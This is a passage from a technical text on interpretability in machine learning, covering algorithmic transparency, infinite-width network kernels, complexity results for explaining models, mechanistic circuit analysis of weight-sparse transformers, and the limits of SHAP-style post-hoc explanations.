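Lipton's third level of transparency concerns the algorithm that trains a model rather than the model itself. In his example, the linear model, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton thinks such a proof gives some confidence that automatic retraining will work as expected, which could matter to a lender that refits its model every night without supervision. He contrasts linear models with deep networks, whose training methods work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to work on a new problem.

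A model can meet this definition without giving its users any information about its decisions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* points out that the definition requires understanding how the algorithm builds a model, but not understanding the finished model or how it computes individual predictions.

### Convex error surfaces

For a model with two parameters, we can treat each pair of values as a place on a map and the model's error on the training data as the height of the ground there. Training usually moves downhill. The surface is convex if a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the surface, as in a bowl. A convex surface has no separate dips where training can get stuck, so a place with no lower ground nearby is as low as any place on the map.

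The squared error of a linear model is convex, but that of even a tiny neural network may not be. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, multiplies the result by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its squared error is (1 − ab)². The error is zero when a and b are both 1 and when both are −1, but it is 1 halfway between, where both are zero, so the error is not convex. The gradient is also zero at that halfway point, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never changes the weights.

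A convex problem can have several equally good solutions, because the bottom of the bowl may be flat. In the earlier example where every applicant's income equals their savings, doubling either one predicts the credit score as well as adding them. Lipton's claim about linear models therefore needs a condition, such as that no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

Ridge regression does not need that condition. It works like the lasso but penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients instead of their absolute values. Two coefficients of 1 add 2 to that sum, while a single coefficient of 2 adds 4, so ridge regression gives income and savings equal weight. For the same reason, it never has two best solutions. If two different sets of coefficients tied for best, the set halfway between them would have no more error and a smaller penalty, so neither could have been best.

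### Provable but unreadable, readable but unproven

A ridge regression with a million features has a unique solution, even with only a thousand training cases. But that solution usually gives every feature a non-zero weight, so a person who spent ten seconds on each multiplication would need almost four months without a break to work out one prediction. If the features are the outputs of an opaque process, a reader cannot interpret the weights either.

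By contrast, anyone can read a small decision tree, but nothing guarantees that it is the best tree of its size unless the analyst uses an exhaustive search such as GOSDT's. Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up. A tree that splits on both switches predicts the lamp perfectly with four leaves. But CART and similar algorithms choose one split at a time, and neither switch alone improves the prediction, since the lamp is on half the time either way. Such an algorithm may stop at once, or start with an irrelevant feature that happens to match the lamp in the training data.

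Whether CART counts as transparent depends on what someone wants to prove. An analyst can trace every step the algorithm takes, which meets part of the definition in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*. But CART fails Lipton's test if the proof has to cover the quality of the solution.

A proof of convergence also does not establish whether the solution is safe to use. Logistic regression has a convex error surface too, so on the pneumonia records it would have converged reliably to a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death.

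### Training an infinitely wide network

To measure what this kind of transparency costs, researchers need an accurate model whose training they can analyse and a similar model whose training they cannot. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, made such a comparison with kernel regression. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the outcome for a new input from its similarity to every training example:

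f(x) = (k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ)) H⁻¹ y.

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new input and training example i, H is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and y lists the correct outputs. If H has an inverse, the formula gives one answer without a search that could get stuck.

The kernel in their comparison comes from a neural network. It counts two images as similar if small changes to the network's parameters would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. In an ordinary network these similarities shift during training, as the parameters change. The wider the network, the less each parameter has to move, and in the limit of infinite width the similarities stay fixed. If u lists the network's current outputs on the training examples, training then follows the equation

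du/dt = −H(u − y).

With one training example, H is a single number h, and after training for time t, the gap between the output and the correct answer is its starting value multiplied by e^(−ht). With many examples, the gap still shrinks to zero if H has an inverse. Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, makes nearly the same prediction as the kernel formula if the network is wide enough and its initial outputs are small.

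They also worked out how to compute the kernel exactly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They tested kernels and ordinary trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy on test images for two designs, one of which averages each filter's output over the whole image before the final layer.

| Layers | Network without averaging (%) | Its kernel (%) | Network with averaging (%) | Its kernel (%) |
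|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel, with 11 layers, was 5.5 points less accurate than the matching network. But the kernels were more accurate than every three-layer network, and without averaging, the 21-layer kernel was more than 11 points less accurate than its network. So even within this one experiment, the difference in accuracy between kernels and networks depends on the design.

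To keep the comparison fair, Arora and colleagues trained the networks without standard techniques such as adding altered copies of the training images. An engineer choosing between a kernel and the best available network would therefore have faced a larger gap.

None of this made the model readable. Classifying one photograph with the kernel formula requires computing the photograph's similarity to each of the 50,000 training images, and each similarity takes a long calculation over pairs of image positions.

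### How the gap changed

The 2019 accuracies are out of date. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found that kernels outperformed fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 but not convolutional networks with averaging. Preparing the images better brought the kernel within one or two points of those convolutional networks, but combining several trained networks again gave much higher accuracy than the kernel.

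Lee and colleagues also found that two common training techniques break the match between wide networks and kernels: a large learning rate, which makes training take bigger steps, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Weight decay raised the accuracy of every type of network they tested by one or two points. An engineer who wants the proof to apply may therefore have to give up techniques that improve accuracy.

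Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies and reached 91.2% accuracy with a kernel. A trained network of the corresponding design had reached 96.0%. The gap of 4.8 points is close to the 2019 figure, but the kernel now made more than twice as many errors as the network, compared with about a third more in 2019. The kernel's table of similarities also grows with the square of the number of examples, and for five million images it took up about 100 terabytes.

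The usual explanation for the gap is that a trained network can adapt its features to the data, while a kernel cannot. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes kernel regression as linear regression on features that are fixed once the network's design is chosen. The proof relies on these fixed features, which make the kernel's training easy to analyse but also limit its accuracy.

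*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) tested this explanation with kernels that learn their similarities from the data. These kernels reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly closing the gap with ResNets, a standard family of image networks that reach about 95%. But fitting the similarities required repeated small adjustments, as in a neural network, so the formula that gives a fixed kernel's solution directly no longer covers all of training.

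Learning features does not always help, though. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) showed that networks can change their features just as much when trained on shuffled labels, which leave them nothing useful to learn. On some artificial tasks, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, networks and kernels improved at a similar rate until about 10,000 examples.

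With very little data, the kernel can even be more accurate. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reports that a kernel beat a ResNet by 1% to 3% when both were trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images. The kernel's results also varied less, which fits the earlier point that a restriction can reduce estimation error enough to offset its disadvantages.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a finished model

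Proofs can also concern trained models. The 3-term rules discussed earlier were hard to find, but questions about a model may also be hard to answer after it has been trained. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) called one class of models more interpretable than another if answering a given question about models in the first class takes fundamentally less computation. They considered models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output.

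Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a job, 3 for a home, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 6. One applicant has everything except a guarantor, scores 8 and is approved. Barceló and colleagues studied three main questions, which have these answers here:

- Minimum change required: how few features would have to change to reverse the decision? One is enough, because without the job the score falls to 4.
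- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of the applicant's features that settles the decision, whatever the others are? The job and the home are enough, with 7 points between them, and no single feature is.
- Counting completions: if we know only some features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? For applicants with a job, six of the eight combinations do.

They also considered whether a computer can check that a proposed set of features determines the decision. In the table, a question is "easy" if a computer can answer it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. Most experts believe that no method this fast exists for the hard questions.

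| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
| Check a sufficient reason | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Minimum sufficient reason | hard (NP-complete) | easy | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Count completions | easy | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

For a linear model, a computer can answer the first three questions by ranking the features according to how much each supports the decision. Counting is harder because many combinations of weights can reach the threshold. A computer can still count quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the lender's score, and it can approximate the count for any linear model. Neither shortcut works for neural networks in general.

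These results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they do not rank trees against linear models. The result for trees may be surprising, since anyone can follow an applicant's path to a leaf. The answers along that path determine the decision, but a shorter list of answers might also determine it, and finding the shortest one is hard.

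The table does not support the usual belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, and adding layers does not move them into a harder category. To distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as small, here the number of features that may change. They showed that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result relies on an unproven assumption about complexity classes and applies only when each weight has a limited number of digits. It also requires a large difference in depth, so it does not show that a six-layer network is more interpretable than a ten-layer one.

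Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results describe the worst case in each class of models, so questions about a particular network may be easy to answer. Their definition also measures a computer's work rather than a person's. A computer can quickly find the minimum change to an input that would alter the output of a linear model with a million features, although nobody could read the model.

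The questions also treat every combination of features as possible, including ones that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restates the questions with an added function that marks which inputs to consider, so an explanation need not cover cases such as a pregnant applicant aged 90.

### Why few studies of the trade-off use this definition

Algorithmic transparency depends on how a model was trained, but most comparisons of accuracy and interpretability start from finished models. Two analysts could reach the same linear formula, one by ridge regression and the other by trial and error, and only the first could prove anything about how it was produced. The definition therefore fits awkwardly into the framework of Dziugaite and colleagues, which sorts models rather than training procedures.

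Defining interpretability as algorithmic transparency would produce classifications that few people asking for interpretability would accept. A kernel machine that compares each photograph with 50,000 others would count as interpretable, but a seven-leaf tree from CART would not. A proof that training converges doesn't explain why a model made a particular decision, which is usually what a judge or a doctor wants to know.

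People who call linear models interpretable often rely on algorithmic transparency without saying so. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed features is neither simulatable nor decomposable, so its defenders can call it interpretable only because of what can be proved about its training.

Lipton argued that choosing between linear and deep models often means choosing between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. Deep networks can work with raw or lightly processed features that people recognise, while linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to predict as well. He cited his own work on clinical records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process a patient's measurements in sequence, only by giving up decomposability. A study that compared only accuracy would find that the linear models lost little accuracy,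 even though a doctor could no longer say what their inputs meant.

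## Reverse-engineered networks (mechanistic understanding)

Researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network to find out what it computes, much as a programmer might study a compiled program to recover its source code. They aim for mechanistic understanding, a tested account of how the network produces a behaviour. A proof that training converges does not provide such an account.

A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" as the next letter. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes one explanation, in which some components search for an earlier "A" and others look up what came after it. Researchers can test this by interfering with those components and checking whether the prediction changes.

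### Four uses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical sense is research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how it turns input into output. The broad technical sense is any research that describes a model's internals. One cultural use covers all work from a particular community that grew out of AI safety research, and the other covers all research on interpreting AI models.

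If a researcher finds a component that is active whenever a model reads French, the finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow sense only if the researcher also shows that changing the component changes what the model does with French text.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish reverse engineering networks from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's output. The term first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image models. Later definitions have kept the idea of reverse engineering, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, current research under this name rarely refers to causality.

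Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. The explanation of "ABABA" would not meet this definition, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern of two letters and how the model produces "B" after finding the earlier one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter definition excludes most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

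Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also ask for an end-to-end account in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) restates their definition, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that a test could refute.

Whether pursuing mechanistic understanding makes a network less accurate can depend on which of these definitions is used. Anyone with access to a network's internals can meet the broad technical definition without changing the network. A complete pathway is much harder to find in an ordinary network, so someone who insists on one has a reason to build networks differently, which can reduce their accuracy.

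### Neurons, superposition and circuits

A neural network is made of units, often called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes networks harder to understand than if each neuron stood for one. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations.

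Two neurons can represent three concepts this way, using the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is nonzero in all three patterns, so its weights and activations have no single meaning. Because the patterns overlap, they interfere, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

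To explain a particular behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to carry it out. They describe the circuit as a set of nodes, such as neurons or larger components, connected by edges that carry information. They test it by ablating components, which means replacing their activations with a fixed value such as zero or the average, and measuring how the output changes. A circuit is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated.

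Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Part of the difficulty is redundancy. If two components can each do the same job, ablating only one changes nothing, so neither seems necessary.

### Studying a network without changing it

Most of this research examines a network that someone has already trained for another purpose. The research does not change the network's weights or predictions, so it does not reduce accuracy.

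One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations h of one layer, converts them into a longer list of features z, and uses those features to reconstruct the activations as D(z). In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the lasso's penalty, applied to the features in use for one input instead of to a model's coefficients. A layer with 1,000 activations might get 8,000 features. One common variant drops the penalty and lets only a fixed number of features, often between 32 and 150, be active for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and try to name the concept the feature represents.

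The reconstruction is never perfect. To test how much its errors matter, researchers replace the original activations with D(z), run the rest of the network as usual and check how much worse its predictions become, usually by measuring the increase in loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90% of the layer's contribution. This percentage depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero. If it had risen to 7.0, the same reconstruction would have recovered 95%.

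The increase in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 measures how incomplete the account is. The layer carried information that later layers used but the features left out. The deployed model is no less accurate, because it still makes its predictions from the original activations, with a loss of 3.0. A better autoencoder would narrow the gap without improving those predictions.

The gap would become a real cost if a company ran the model on the reconstruction, perhaps to ensure that every prediction passed through named features. The company would then be deploying a different model. The information the features leave out is like the information a concept bottleneck model carries in its side channel.

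A small gap does not prove the account is right. Cross-layer transcoders, a related tool, use sparse features to approximate the computation of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs.

Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never activate. They also warn that improving sparsity and reconstruction scores does not reliably make the features more useful.

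Autoencoder features may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the ordinary neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers who trace circuits through these neurons avoid the reconstruction gap.

### Building a network that is easier to study

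Researchers can also build or train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. This restricts the choice of model, which can reduce accuracy.

An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's value by a share that depends on how large the value is compared with the others in the layer. In a layer with two neurons, values of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. Suppressing the weaker neurons in this way discourages a network from spreading a concept over many neurons. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) summarises the result as more neurons that were interpretable at first glance, with little loss of performance. But the SoLU researchers noted that such changes can also hide features, so having more readable neurons does not guarantee that more of the computation is readable.

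SoLU limits which neurons are active for a given input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformer language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models.

After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that level, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs keeps 1,000 of its million possible connections, an average of one per output. A weight set to zero can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

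### Measuring the size of a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which one opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that still performed well enough:

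1. They gave every node a switch. Nodes include individual neurons and the points where a component reads from or writes to the channels that layers share.
2. They fixed the activation of each switched-off node at its average over the training text.
3. They trained the switches to reduce the task loss and the size of the circuit together, aiming for a task loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the correct option a probability of about 86% on a typical example.
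4. They counted the edges that remained, where an edge is a non-zero weight connecting two nodes.

Their interpretability score is the geometric mean of the edge counts for the 20 tasks, which is the 20th root of their product. This keeps a single very large circuit from dominating the score. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. They compared the score with pretraining loss, the model's loss on general Python code.

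The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The circuits also passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. Ablating everything outside the circuit left the model able to do the task, while ablating only the circuit made it perform much worse.

Some of the difference may come from how they counted edges. Their pruning removes nodes, not individual edges, so every non-zero weight between the remaining nodes counts. In a dense model, that is almost every possible connection, including many that may hardly matter for the task.

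### Closing a string and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. To check whether people could understand the circuits, they studied three by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. They chose these three because they looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may be harder to understand.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its computation has two steps:

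1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component, called an attention head, copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

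A harder task is deciding whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects the opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

This averaging should make the model mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

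The mistake on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs they had not used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partially interpretable.

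### What weight sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights constant and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the pretraining loss rose, a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Larger models improved this trade-off. When the total number of weights increased but the number of non-zero weights stayed the same, both the loss and the circuit size fell. The larger model can place its non-zero weights in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them.

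The size of a sparse model's disadvantage therefore depends on what a comparison holds constant. If a sparse and a dense model have equal pretraining loss, the sparse one performs no worse but needs far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. With equal computation, the sparse model would instead make worse predictions.

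Better methods might remove some of that inefficiency, since many neurons in the sparse models currently do nothing. But Gao and colleagues think scattered non-zero weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable systems. They have not yet kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

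Leo Gao later wrote in an online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost" in training. He described having to train special models as a downside his team accepted to get clean circuits, rather than as the purpose of the work.

A sparse model might also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This approach would leave the dense model's accuracy unchanged, but so far they have tried it on only two simple tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second.

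### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning can find a circuit that does a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested whether those circuits matched the models' computations. "Unfaithful" here means that a circuit misrepresents a network's computation, not that a model's written reasoning does.

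Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the replication does not depend on how edges in dense models are counted. On two of three language tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

One test of pruning used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. A small, accurate circuit may therefore be partly a product of the pruning.

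Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. Two rules give the right pronoun in these sentences: match the first person's gender, or choose the opposite of the second person's. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points. Of the circuits from the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many used only the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender.

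Individual nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit and the original model. One node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit. A researcher who studied only that circuit would give the node a clear label that was wrong for the original model.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The models in these tests had only two layers, and Drori set ablated activations to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using the average would have given circuits that describe the model more accurately, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their ablation test was imperfect. Until a better test is available, the 16-fold difference is stronger evidence about the size of the circuits that pruning finds than about how the models work.

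### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a chosen task, but a weight may do other things in other contexts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could identify all the places in ordinary text where a single weight matters.

They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule describing them. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere and L_f the loss after this partial restoration, then

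recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

A recovery of 100% means that the weight's effect comes entirely from places the rule identifies. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if recovery was at least 75% where the rule applied and at most 25% where it did not. The rule was not allowed to apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that covered every token would recover the full effect without explaining it.

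One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues had an effect only at the Python words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight at those words recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new text samples was reliably high enough.

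| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models did better on every version of the test, and the difference was clearest on the strictest one. The models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied widely. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any of the columns.

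Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as trivially interpretable, since they contribute nothing. About 99% of that model's weights are zero, so including them raises the interpretable share from 15% to more than 99%. Both figures are correct, but the 15% figure covers only the weights that affect the model's output.

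The test is also meant to show only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Its rules look at nearby tokens and can't easily express a condition like "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may fail the test even though they have a simple meaning.

Oskin defines a readable unit differently. In his "legible transformers", "legible" describes the network's internal units, not its written reasoning. Each feed-forward unit takes two signals between 0 and 1, A and B, and computes either A × B, which is high when both are present, or A × (1 − B), which is high when A is present without B. Oskin calls a signal legible if it is crisp (more than half its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1) and contextual (it varies enough across inputs).

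Crispness alone is not enough, because a signal that is always 1 is perfectly crisp but carries no information. When Oskin trained a model for crispness without requiring variation, only 2% of its feed-forward signals were legible and its predictions became much worse. In a later version, 78% of the feed-forward signals and 50% of the corresponding signals in the attention heads were legible.

Oskin reports that these models predict about as well as a conventional one, but each had only 125 million parameters and he trained each version only once. A signal can also be legible without having a meaning that anyone can name. Oskin could match the outputs of only 38.7% of the feed-forward signals to a recognisable category of words. Far fewer of these signals would therefore qualify under a definition that required decomposability than under Oskin's.

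### Whether a circuit diagram makes a model simulatable or decomposable

A person with a list of the weights could work through the nine edges of the string-closing circuit in a few minutes. The circuit is therefore simulatable, but the full model is not, because these sparse models can have millions of non-zero weights. Simulating the circuit can substitute for simulating the model only to the extent that the circuit is faithful to it. In Drori's circuits, that fidelity can be high on the sentences used for pruning and low on slightly different ones.

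Understanding a mechanism can also help people predict some of a model's behaviour even if they can't simulate it. For example, someone who knows that a model averages its bracket signal can expect it to fail on long lists, but they would need the weights to work out how long a list has to be before it fails.

The string-closing circuit is close to decomposable because its main parts have names that fit what they do in the task, but this is not true of the rest of the network. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from a particular task.

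A correct diagram can also lack both properties. Gao and colleagues describe earlier circuits built from autoencoder features, with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Even if every edge were right, nobody could work out a prediction from such a diagram by hand, and some of its features might have no recognisable meaning.

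## Explanations added after training and understanding as users rate it

A company with an accurate black-box model can leave it unchanged and explain its predictions afterwards. Many of these post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

LIME and SHAP are two widely used attribution methods. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the model's output varies, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, as Garouani and colleagues explain, and divides a prediction among the features much as a team divides its winnings among the players.

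### Dividing one prediction among the features

Suppose a lender's black box scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on whether they have a job and whether they have savings. Applicants without a job get 30, whether or not they have savings. Applicants with a job get 50 if they have no savings and 90 if they do. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 50.

SHAP explains why an applicant with a job and savings scores 40 points above the average. It reveals her features to the model one at a time. While a feature is hidden, SHAP fills in other applicants' values and averages the resulting scores.

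1. If SHAP reveals the job first, the average rises from 50 to 70, so the job adds 20 points. Revealing the savings then adds another 20.
2. If SHAP reveals the savings first, the average rises from 50 to 60, so the savings add 10 points. Revealing the job then adds another 30.
3. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives 25 points for the job and 15 for the savings.

The contributions add up to exactly 40, but they are easy to misread. If this applicant lost her savings, her score would fall by 40 points, not 15. For an applicant with savings but no job, the same calculation gives the savings 5 points, even though savings make no difference to the score of anyone without a job.

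Each added feature doubles the number of combinations to average, so 23 features produce more than eight million. Software therefore often uses shortcuts or samples, but Garouani and colleagues report that existing tools still scale poorly to large data sets.

### Why explanations can seem free

SHAP only feeds inputs to the model and reads its outputs, so it has no effect on accuracy. If such an explanation is enough to make a model interpretable, the lender can choose the most accurate model available and needs only extra computing time to explain it.

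The claim about accuracy is correct, but Rudin disputes the claim that the explanation makes the model understandable. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. If the second model always matched the black box, the lender could use it instead. Any explanation that is simpler than every exact description of the model must be wrong for some inputs.

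This argument applies when someone uses SHAP values as a general account of the model, but not directly to the values for one applicant, which add up to her exact score. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how good such a general account is by averaging the attributions for each value of a feature, adding up the averages, and checking how well the total reproduces the model's output on new cases.

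In the lender's case, having a job adds 20 points on average and lacking one subtracts 20. Having savings adds 10 and lacking them subtracts 10.

| Applicant | Black box's score | Score rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 90 | 80 |
| Job only | 50 | 60 |
| Savings only | 30 | 40 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 |

The rebuilt score reproduces 83% of the variation in the black box's scores, but it is 10 points off for everyone. If the lender approves applicants who score at least 55, someone with only a job passes on the rebuilt score but fails on the black box's. The rebuilt score adds up separate contributions, so, like a GAM, it misses interactions such as the fact that savings help only people with jobs.

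Selbæk and Hammer applied their test to 13 real and nine artificial data sets. They also deliberately damaged some explanations to see which quality measures would detect the damage. Measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on a few features scored the damaged explanations higher than the intact ones, so a more concentrated explanation may be less informative.

### What 90% fidelity means for one person

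Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose a black-box model refuses 200 of 1,000 loan applicants, and the lender explains that the model refuses people who earn less than $30,000. This rule matches the model's decision in 900 cases. Of the other 100 applicants, 60 earn more than $30,000 but were refused, and 40 earn less but were approved.

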